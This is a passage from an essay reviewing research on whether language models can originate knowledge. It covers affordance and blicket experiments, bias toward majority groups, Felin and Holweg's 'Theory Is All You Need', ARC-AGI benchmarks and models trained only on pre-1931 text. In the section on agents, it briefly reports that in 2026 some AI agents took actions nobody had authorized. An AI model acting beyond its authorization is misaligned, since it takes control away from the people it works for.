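Gopnik's part of the argument comes from research on how children learn. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, distinguish passing on what others already know from discovering something new by observing and acting on the world. Human culture needs both, since there would be nothing worth imitating if nobody innovated. They argue that language models are powerful engines of imitation, and that their failures can help show which abilities require contact with the world.

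They tested this with everyday objects. In one example, participants chose between a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The imitation version had participants pick the object that went best with a cardboard coffee sleeve, which was the lid. The innovation version had them pick the object that could replace the sleeve for holding a hot cup, which was the pot. Children aged three to seven picked the expected object 88 percent of the time in the imitation version and the useful object 85 percent of the time in the innovation version. Adults scored 85 and 96 percent. The language models of early 2023 did almost as well as people at imitation but much worse at innovation, where they tended to choose the lid.

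A second experiment used a box that plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes two. Four-year-olds tried blocks on the box and worked out the rule. When Yiu and colleagues described the children's observations to several models, the models struggled to do the same. The box and the word "blicket" are both invented, so memory is little help. However, the models only got a description of experiments that the children had run themselves.

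Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, repeated the object test with newer models and 20 new problems. They made it harder by adding a second object that people associate with the missing tool, and in one version they offered nine objects instead of four. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The first column gives the published results of the original experiment, which included GPT-4.

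| | Original test, 3 objects | New test, 4 objects | New test, 9 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7 | 88.2 | 79.1 |
| Children | 85.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object first | not tested | 86.0 | not tested |
| Random choice | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 |

When GPT-4o had to assess each object before choosing, its score was not significantly different from that of adults. It scored lower than adults when there were nine objects, but Gjerde and colleagues didn't ask it to assess each object in that version, so the gap may overstate the difference in ability. They also dispute how Yiu and colleagues interpreted the original results. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, which is a smaller gap than the 10.5 points between children and adults, and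 nobody takes that larger gap as evidence that children can't innovate.

The models' explanations show what changed between versions. Asked how to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 rejected a wig because it is a hair accessory. GPT-4o chose the wig every time and explained that the hair could work like bristles. Neither model identified a ruler as a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes, though 80 percent of people did. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this use may be hard to learn without having handled such objects.

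More recent results are less encouraging but harder to interpret. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 14,000 tasks in which they had to choose both an object and the part of it to use, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, the models chose the right object 51 percent of the time, but the right object and part only 19 percent of the time. They did better when the solution was a common one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 18 percent on the stricter measure, even though it had generated the tasks and the answer key. This may be because inventing a problem for a known solution is much easier than finding the solution, or because many of the tasks have several reasonable answers. Testing people on the same tasks would help to decide between these explanations. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

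So the early claim that text alone isn't enough for this kind of tool use now looks too strong. Yet success on the test doesn't quite amount to innovation in Gopnik's sense. Somebody else put the wig on the list, and anyone who has read enough about hair and bristles could know that they are similar. GPT-4o combined things people already knew in a way it probably hadn't seen, which goes beyond the usual meaning of imitation but falls short of discovering a new fact about the world.

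Some scholars who share the cultural view don't accept Gopnik's starting point. In *LLMs as cultural technologies*, Farrell (2025) contrasts Gopnik's position with Leif Weatherby's. Weatherby argues that the most important properties of language don't depend on its connection to the world or to anyone's intentions, so a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent it from capturing language.

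### Whose knowledge it is

A proxy for human knowledge can't represent everyone equally. Farrell and colleagues point out that training makes a model accurate on average, so it will be most accurate on what is common in its data. This can make it less accurate about a minority. Suppose 98 percent of the training text concerns one group and 2 percent concerns another, and the model can learn either of two rules.

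- Rule A is right 95 percent of the time for the large group and 50 percent for the small one. Its average is 94.1 percent.
- Rule B is right 94 percent of the time for the large group and 90 percent for the small one. Its average is 93.9 percent.

Training favors rule A, which gains one point for the large group and loses 40 for the small one. A big model may have room for both rules, but the pressure to favor the large group is always there. Farrell and Shalizi add that a model may give no sign that a case is unusual.

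Later training can further skew whose views a model reflects. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. Some models trained on human ratings leaned toward liberal views, and the models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch.

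Some knowledge is missing from a model's training data because nobody wrote it down. People can ride a bicycle or judge when dough is ready without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. People also withhold what they know on purpose. Farrell and Shalizi cite research on authoritarian states, which suppress the open dissent that an AI system would need as training data to predict unrest.

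Comparing a language model to a market price overstates what the model can pick up in one respect, because a price can reflect knowledge that people reveal only through what they do. A farmer who can tell from the look of her wheat that the harvest will be poor may hold back some of last year's grain. That nudges the price up, even if she never tells anyone and couldn't describe exactly what she saw. A language model learns about the wheat only if somebody records it. Developers narrow the gap somewhat by commissioning professionals to write out how they work, but this captures only what the professionals can put into words.

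### Losing variety

A summary of people's views can be correct on average and still lose the differences among them. Suppose 60 percent of people would answer yes to a question and 40 percent would answer no. A model that picks answers at random in those proportions preserves the disagreement. If the model instead always gives the most probable answer, it outputs yes every time, and someone who asked it a thousand times would conclude that everyone agrees.

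Farrell and colleagues worry that models could make culture more uniform in this way, but they leave the question open and suggest that several models with different perspectives could debate one another. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found some evidence for the worry in a 2024 experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, even though it made the collection less varied. The experiment tested one model and one kind of writing, so it can't establish what happens to a culture over years. The effect might be much smaller for writers who use different models or ask for unusual ideas.

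Farrell and Shalizi describe a similar risk in government. When officials ask the public to comment on a proposed rule, a language model can group thousands of comments and summarize the main positions. But the summary is likely to leave out a problem that only one commenter thought of, and that comment may be the most valuable.

### Models in place of research subjects

Variety matters most when researchers use models in place of people, a role Messeri and Crockett call the Surrogate. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing psychological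 models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it works as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could remember far longer strings of digits than any ordinary person. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer, and Centaur often went on predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the choice data that let it make these predictions without understanding the task.

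The dispute resembles the one over networks that predicted orbits without Newton's law, and the practical lesson is similar. Psychologists could use a model like Centaur to try out an experiment cheaply before recruiting anyone, as long as the experiment resembles those in the training data. The model is a poor substitute for people when psychologists are looking for behaviour that no theory or earlier experiment would lead them to expect. A surprising answer might be a discovery about people or a quirk of the model, and psychologists could only find out which by running an experiment with people.

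### One model, many speakers

On the simulator view, what a model knows depends on whom it is imitating, whereas the views discussed so far give each model a single body of knowledge. A model that predicts text has to predict what all sorts of writers would say, including writers who are wrong. With the same weights, it may attribute cholera to foul air when continuing the diary of a London doctor in 1850, but will attribute it to contaminated water when continuing a modern textbook.

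In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) builds on work by the pseudonymous writer Janus and by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. He separates the model, which he calls the substrate, from the characters it simulates, and advises against treating the model as a person. The characters can have beliefs and personalities, at least as characters in a novel do, and one character can simulate another. In an earlier study, he and colleagues had a model play an expert simulating a child who had to imagine what a friend was thinking. The same model can therefore appear more or less capable, depending on the character.

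According to Milička, saying that language models can do something means that somebody has found a character who can, while saying that they cannot means only that nobody has found one yet. This is a useful warning about hasty negative results. For example, GPT-4o's score on the tool test rose by almost five points when the researchers asked it to consider the objects separately. Taken literally, though, Milička's view means that nobody can ever confirm that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. Researchers can get around this by fixing the prompts in advance or by saying how hard they searched. A prompt that contains the answer shouldn't count, because then the knowledge came from whoever wrote the prompt.

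The view also affects who the proxy stands for. A chatbot's developer shapes its default character in post-training, and that character isn't an average of the people in the training data. A user who wants to know how farmers see a policy could ask the model to answer as a farmer, but it would answer like the farmers portrayed in texts, many of which are by other people. Santurkar and colleagues found that this kind of request helped only a little, which suggests that the problem is real.

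### Catalogs don't carry out tasks

An obvious objection to comparing a model to a library catalog is that a model can also take actions. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks with other software, such as booking a flight or repairing a program, and in 2026 some AI agents took actions that nobody had authorized.

Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, but they wrote in 2025 that all existing systems were very far from human abilities such as building new models of the world and setting new goals. Shalizi says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. In his view, models don't have goals even in the way that a thermostat does. Farrell and Shalizi add that language models are not optimizers, meaning systems that search for the best way to reach a goal. An optimizer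 adjusts the weights during training, but they don't think this makes the model itself an optimizer. They cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned.

Shalizi's point is about the model by itself, and it is plausible there. But a thermostat has a goal only because it has a sensor and a switch, and Milička argues that a language model also needs such a connection to the world before the question of agency arises. Once software runs the model's text as commands and feeds back the results, the combined system has the equivalent of a sensor and a switch. If that system deletes a file, it makes little difference to the owner whether the system is an agent or a program predicting what an agent would do.

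Markets and bureaucracies are better comparisons than catalogs for answering this objection, because they show how a system could cause harm on a large scale without wanting anything. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes them as having drives or tendencies, but not agendas. A bureaucracy can do terrible things that none of its members intended. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

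Bureaucracies act through people, who can question an order or decide that it makes no sense in their district. Farrell and Shalizi value this discretion because local officials often know things that their superiors don't. But when a model's output goes straight to another program, there may be nobody to question it.

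## The argument that a model cannot go beyond curated past data

If a language model passes on what people have written, it may seem that it can't know anything they didn't. The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, defend this conclusion at length, and Felin and Sako (2025), in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, give a shorter version for computer scientists. They argue against people like the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said in 2018 that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible".

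Put together, the two papers argue as follows:

1. A model's output is a function of its training data and its prompt.
2. The training data record what people had observed, thought and written by the time training ended.
3. Training makes a claim more probable the more often the data contain it, whether or not it is true.
4. The model has no other way to find out what is true, because it can't reason about causes or run experiments.
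5. So a model can't originate knowledge that goes beyond the record or contradicts it, except by a fluke.

Felin and Holweg accept that models write sentences nobody has written before, and they think that calling a model a "stochastic parrot" underestimates it. They see a language model as a kind of universal translator that turns one way of saying something into another. They acknowledge in a note that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they consider unique to people. Felin and Sako are less cautious. They describe how people question data and run experiments to get new data, and conclude, "These steps cannot be automated."

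### Galileo and the Wright brothers

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the earth moves around the sun. Most of the astronomy in its training data would come from Aristotle, Ptolemy and textbooks based on them, which put the earth at the center and predicted the positions of the planets well. Copernicus's 1543 book would make up a tiny share. They conclude that the model would call Galileo's view delusional and would be more likely to endorse astrology, which the astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in popular writings. On their account, the model could not use the statistics of the text to tell an unpopular idea that is right from a popular one that is wrong.

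Their longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. In the fall of 1903, Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in front of a crowd, and the New York Times estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight that December.

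Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg mistakenly say he sent the letter to Langley in 1899. They call this gap between a belief and the available evidence a data–belief asymmetry, and they think new knowledge depends on it. Because the Wrights believed in flight, they asked why earlier attempts had failed and identified lift, propulsion and steering as the problems to solve. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, but the Wrights watched how birds position their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. They then designed their airplane using new measurements of their own.

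### What curation adds to the argument

A model's training data never includes the whole record of the past, because people choose what goes into it, for example by filtering text out. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models learned little about the subject, and it was still hard to teach them with further training on as many as 300 million tokens of the removed kind of material. But they could use the information when it was in the prompt. The models didn't reconstruct the missing knowledge from the rest of their training data, which supports part of Felin and Holweg's argument.

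People also rate answers, usually by choosing the better of two replies. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from 2025, contains more than 40,000 such comparisons on subjects including science and programming.

Developers increasingly pay specialists to write or correct examples. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help teach its AI to build financial models. A month earlier, xAI had laid off about 500 general data workers and said it would greatly expand its team of specialists, according to Business Insider.

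Curation matters most for the claim that frequency decides what a model says. If a developer deletes a thousand copies of a rumor and shows the model one careful study ten times, the study will have more influence, even though the rumor was far more common on the web. A curator in 1633 who admired Galileo could have trained a model that agreed with him, but the judgment would have been the curator's. Felin and Holweg make a similar point in a note, where they say that the choice of data, the design of the network and the scoring of its outputs all imply "mini-theories of what is important".

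Human rating strengthens the argument in one respect, because raters can reward only what they recognize as good. Most educated raters in 1633 would probably have marked down an answer that sided with Galileo.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on curation, because a model trained on a complete, unfiltered archive would still have learned only from the past. Commissioned examples are a partial exception. A developer can ask a banker to make a new spreadsheet, although the banker will mostly add what bankers already know.

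### New conclusions from old facts

The argument starts from the true premise that a model's output depends only on its training and its prompt, apart from chance in picking each token. But the output can still be new knowledge, because no one may know a function's value even when its inputs are known to everyone.

For example, whether 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 is prime depends only on the definition of a prime and the rules of arithmetic, which people have known for more than two thousand years. Nobody knew the answer until October 2024, when a volunteer computing project found that the number, which has more than 41 million digits, is prime. All theorems similarly follow from axioms that mathematicians accepted before anyone had a proof. A computer that finds a proof therefore adds to human knowledge without new observations.

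Felin and Holweg could reply that a language model only rephrases and doesn't derive anything. That may be true of a particular model, but it is a claim about what the model learned in training, and it doesn't follow from the fact that outputs depend on inputs. Researchers have to test it, as they did when they checked whether GPT-3's subtraction problems appeared in its training data.

Old facts about the physical world can also have consequences that nobody has noticed. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published an example involving Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small arteries of the fingers and toes contract too strongly in the cold. Some medical papers reported that people with the syndrome tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together easily. Other papers, on diet, reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, reduces clumping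 and relaxes blood vessels. The two groups didn't cite each other. Swanson read both sets of papers and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed the contraction of the arteries in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those who had it because of another disease.

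Swanson called such connections undiscovered public knowledge. Felin and Holweg accept that a model can combine the word associations in its data in new ways, but they doubt that it can go beyond those combinations. Swanson's case shows that a combination of published facts can itself be a discovery, but not that a language model can make one, because a person had to recognize which connection was worth proposing. Ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million possible pairs, and most of them yield no discovery. Swanson's reading also gave him only a hypothesis, and doctors had to treat patients to find out whether it was right.

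### How far frequency decides the answer

Felin and Holweg treat a model a bit like an opinion poll of its training data, in which the majority view wins. But a language model predicts what follows a particular prompt, and the majority view can differ from one prompt to another.

Suppose the 1633 training data contain 1,000 passages about whether the earth moves, and only 20 of them say that it does. A model that matched these frequencies would side with Galileo 2 percent of the time. Now suppose that 12 of the 1,000 passages discuss the phases of Venus, and that ten of those 12 favor a moving earth. Given a prompt about the phases of Venus, the same model would side with Galileo with probability

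10/12 ≈ 0.83.

The example is plausible. Galileo had seen through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the moon does, which is impossible in Ptolemy's system. Asking the model about this observation would steer it toward the small part of its data written by people who took the observation seriously.

Rosco Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, makes a similar objection. He compares the instructions that a developer puts at the start of a conversation to a personality, which combines with evidence to shape a person's beliefs. When he asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, it said no. He then told it to act as a creative scientist who looks for theories to justify unexpected phenomena, and it speculated that a table might have some rudimentary awareness.

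The experiment shows that a model can state a view that most of its training data contradict. It is a weaker answer to the Galileo example, because the same instruction would presumably also produce a fluent defense of astrology. Felin and Holweg ask how a model could tell which unpopular view is right, and a model that argues for whatever view the user requests has not shown that it can tell.

A claim's influence on a model depends on more than how often it appears. Training tends to replace a list of examples with the rule behind them, so a few pages that explain many observations could influence a model more than their number suggests.

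The Galileo example also depends on hindsight. In 1633 the evidence didn't settle whether the earth moves. The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system, but they fit Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth. If the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. A model would have summarized the evidence better by describing the question as open than by stating with certainty that Galileo was right. Researchers have since trained language models only on old text, so this part of the argument can now be tested.

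Felin and Holweg's account of training also covers only text prediction. When a model learns from its own attempts, which a program checks, an answer that is rare in the data can become the most probable one because it passes the check.

### People learn from the past too

One objection is that the Wright brothers also got their ideas from what they had seen and read. Felin and Holweg reply that people can go further beyond what they have learned than models can. Their example is language. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in its first five years, while they estimate that the latest models of early 2024 had trained on 13 trillion tokens. A child would need about 1.8 million years to hear that many. Even so, children produce sentences unlike any they have heard.

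The comparison shows that people need far less text than models to learn a language. It doesn't show that models are confined to what they have read, and models do produce sentences unlike any in their data. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that children also have other sources of information, since they can see and touch the things people talk about.

They also argue that people can hold beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. According to them, "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight". A Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs using Bayes' rule, which says that

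new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

A long series of failures is weaker evidence that something is impossible than it looks. Suppose someone gives powered flight a 10 percent chance of being achievable, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that 100 attempts have failed. If flight is impossible, all 100 were bound to fail. If it is possible but so difficult that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The odds fall to 0.37 × 1/9 ≈ 0.04, or a probability of about 4 percent.

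There was also evidence in favor of flight. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before he died, and in 1896 Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew about 3,300 feet. If that flight was five times as likely in a world where people could eventually fly as in one where they couldn't, the belief that they could rises from 4 percent to about 17 percent.

That is still well below half, but it may be enough to justify an experiment. A test that costs $1,000 and has a 17 percent chance of success is worth running if success is worth more than about $6,000. The Wrights could have done everything they did while thinking they would probably fail. So a data–belief asymmetry can motivate people, but it isn't necessary for discovery.

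Holding a contrarian belief is also no sign that it is true. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose a case where the contrarians turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. The Wrights needed wind tunnel tests, not just their belief in flight, to learn which wings worked.

The wind tunnel supports the most convincing part of Felin and Holweg's argument. Some facts don't follow from anything in the record and can only be learned by measuring something. Hunter concedes that a model that can't act on its environment can't gain new knowledge about it. But he points out that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a model could learn to choose the next action as it learns to choose the next word.

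If a model runs a test through laboratory equipment and gets the result back, its next answer depends on a measurement that wasn't in its training data. The limit therefore applies to systems cut off from the world, and to people in the same position. Even a distinguished scientist like LeConte couldn't find out how wings produce lift by comparing the weights of birds.

The remaining dispute is mostly about choosing what to test. Felin and Holweg regard formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and they credit the Wrights' success to dividing flight into the right three problems. An AI system that tests 500 wing shapes after an engineer tells it to maximize lift produces new data, but the engineer supplied the question. Researchers can test whether a system can find good questions without that help. The Wrights also remembered each experiment, whereas a model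 with fixed weights needs notes or further training to keep a result.

### The puzzles that models used to fail

Felin and Sako support their argument with simple tasks that people could do but models often failed. In one, the researcher swaps b and u in the alphabet, so that it begins a, u, c, d and b comes after t. If "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", what does "q r s t" become? The last letter moves one place forward, so the answer is "q r s b". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported in 2024 that models often failed such problems, though they did well with the ordinary alphabet. In another task, Alice has four brothers and one sister, and the question is how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is two, Alice and her sister, but many models said one.

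These were reasonable signs that the models relied on familiar patterns. But in 2025, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that a model could handle the altered alphabets when it could write and run short programs. That suggests the model had understood the puzzle but had trouble keeping track of the letters' positions. The puzzle about Alice is now a less useful test, because it has been on the internet since 2024 and newer models may have seen the answer.

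Felin and Holweg also cite a 2024 experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in which models got rapidly worse when they learned from text that earlier models had written. They take this as evidence that models don't reason. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human text in the training data can prevent the decline. The K2 models also learned from a lot of machine-written text and still performed well.

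The most important test Felin and Sako cite is one the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The same unstated rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Some tasks are secret, so a model can't have memorized their answers.

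Felin and Sako wrote that people still did much better on the ARC tests than any AI system, including OpenAI's o3. That was already doubtful. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7 percent on a secret set of tasks, and 87.5 percent with much more computing. Ordinary people averaged 64 percent on a public set in a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, though scores on the two sets aren't strictly comparable. The claim is now clearly out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has scored 98 percent at 52 cents per task.

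ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, is closer to what Felin and Holweg mean by experimenting. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to try things to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation says in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games, and the best model at the time scored 0.5 percent. The table shows how that score changed within six months.

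| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard software | September 2026 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's features | September 2026 | 99.9 |

The last two rows come from the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Both are for the same model, run with different harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and return its moves. The harness with the higher score used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's prompt. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models.

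These results refute the claim that AI systems can't solve new problems that children find easy. They also show that a model can learn something it wasn't told by acting and watching what happens. However, the secret tasks follow a known format, and developers can train their models on many similar puzzles, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will do as well on completely different kinds of problems. People also designed every game and knew its rules and goal in advance, so a model that wins hasn't discovered anything new to science. It also didn't have to decide which question was worth asking. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

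### Investors who follow the data

Felin and Sako are mainly interested in business decisions, where they think relying on past data can be costly. They give the example of Airbnb, whose founders thought travelers would stay in strangers' homes if a website could match them with hosts and create trust, for instance through ratings. Experts dismissed the idea, and Felin and Sako say there was no evidence that it was plausible. This overstates the case, because people had been renting out vacation homes online since the 1990s. But nobody could have known from those rentals whether ratings would persuade people to share an apartment with a stranger, so the founders had to try it.

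One success story can't show whether following the data is usually a mistake. Felin and Sako's best evidence is *Data-driven Investors*, a study by the finance researcher Maxime Bonelli of what happened when venture capital firms adopted machine learning and similar tools. These firms invest in young companies that might grow very quickly. Bonelli explains his method in HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025). Dozens of firms had built systems that automatically track startups and score their prospects based on how earlier startups had done. To measure how novel a startup was, Bonelli compared its business description with those of startups in the same industry that venture capitalists had already funded. He called a startup "backward-similar" if the descriptions were very similar.

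Firms that adopted the tools put more of their money into backward-similar startups. Within that group, they got better at picking companies that survived and raised more money. But they became less likely to fund the rare companies that went public or obtained highly cited patents.

The firms that adopted the tools might already have been more cautious. To account for this, Bonelli used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made it much cheaper to start software and web companies. The number of startups rose sharply in some industries, so investors there had more candidates to review and a stronger reason to automate, whatever kinds of companies they preferred. The results were in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the tools caused the change.

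Avoiding failures can be a bad strategy in venture capital, because a few huge successes bring in most of the profits. Suppose two investors both put $1 million into each of 20 startups. The first has four failures and 16 companies that each return $2 million, for a total of $32 million. The second has ten failures but gets back more than twice as much, $68 million, because one company returns $50 million and the other nine return $2 million each.

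For these tools, Bonelli's findings fit Felin and Sako's argument well. A program trained on past outcomes has data on thousands of ordinary startups and very few spectacular ones, and the next spectacular one may not resemble them. But the tools scored companies using historical data, which is different from what a general-purpose language model does. The study also measured what investors did after adopting the tools, and the investors decided how to use the scores. A firm could use the same software to find startups unlike any it had funded before.

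Other research is more favorable to the tools. Crumling (2024) found that venture capitalists who adopted data technologies became more likely to invest outside their usual networks, in places with little history of venture capital. Data can therefore widen an investor's search as well as narrow it. This is consistent with Bonelli, because a company in a new place can have a familiar business plan. Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes a study by Davenport, who compared investors' choices with an algorithm's predictions. Investors had backed many startups whose failure was predictable, apparently because they gave too much weight to backgrounds, such as where the founders went to school. He calculated that these choices had cost investors $900 million in returns on $9 billion of investments.

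Felin and Sako also cite a study of startup competitions by Luca Gius, in which disagreement among the judges predicted a startup's success better than anything else. They conclude that AI can't capture what makes such companies valuable. Yet disagreement is easy to measure, so if it predicts success, a program could use the spread of the judges' scores as an input and favor startups that divide opinion.

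That would still require people to look at the startups and disagree about them, which may be happening less often. Saïd Business School's *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists* reports that firms increasingly use AI to filter startups before anyone reviews them, so fewer get a partner's attention. A partner with an unusual theory about what will succeed can't back a company that fits it if the software has already removed that company from the list.

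## Tests on events and discoveries later than the training data

A current chatbot can write out a derivation of Einstein's equations of gravity, but this doesn't show that it could have discovered them, because its training data contain many copies of the derivation. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which researchers call lookahead bias. A model that seems to predict an event may only be recalling it from its training data.

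Telling the model to pretend it's 1900 doesn't solve this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a model playing an investor in 1928 might advise everyone to sell because of the 1929 crash, without mentioning the crash.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they shouldn't know about yet. Researchers can do this with the strongest models available, but they have to find a suitable discovery and use it before the next round of training. Parts of it may also have circulated in talks and preprints before the cutoff. Alternatively, researchers can create what the AI researcher Owain Evans calls a vintage language model by training a new model only on old text.

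### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model when it appeared in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. The cutoff was legally convenient because works from 1930 had just come out of copyright in the United States.

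The team also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests overall. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the date. According to the documentation for talkie's software, the two collections also cover different subjects. The old text is also in much worse condition, because every page had to be scanned and converted to text by character-recognition software. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, this turned "Munchkins" into "unchkins". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount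 of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

### Surprise at later events

If talkie's training data really stops in 1930, the model should assign lower probabilities to descriptions of later events. Levine and colleagues tested this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They calculated surprise by dividing the pretraining penalty in bits by the length of the text in bytes. For example, if a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

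Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, rose for the vintage models around their respective cutoffs. It stayed nearly level for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data presumably covered all the events.

The rise is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than it looks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on histories that narrate events year by year, and found a gradual rise that began before 1840. The court chronicles in the model's training data end with the reign that finished in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. Other models of older text also showed a rise, including one whose training data contained the test history. So the curve mostly reflects how much of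 each year's record is in a model's training data.

The probability a model gives to a sentence about a later event isn't a good measure of foresight. "An earthquake strikes Japan" is easy to predict in any decade, whereas a sentence about a transistor is hard for a model whose training data doesn't contain the word. A better test would compare pairs that use the same words, such as "Germany invaded Poland" and "Poland invaded Germany", and check whether the model gives a higher probability to the one that happened.

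### How later knowledge gets in

A vintage model is only useful for these tests if its training data really are old. Luo and colleagues therefore asked several models whether they knew about 1,744 events from before and after their cutoffs. A strict score required the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed score required only the information. The table gives the scores as percentages.

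| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version on the strict score | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

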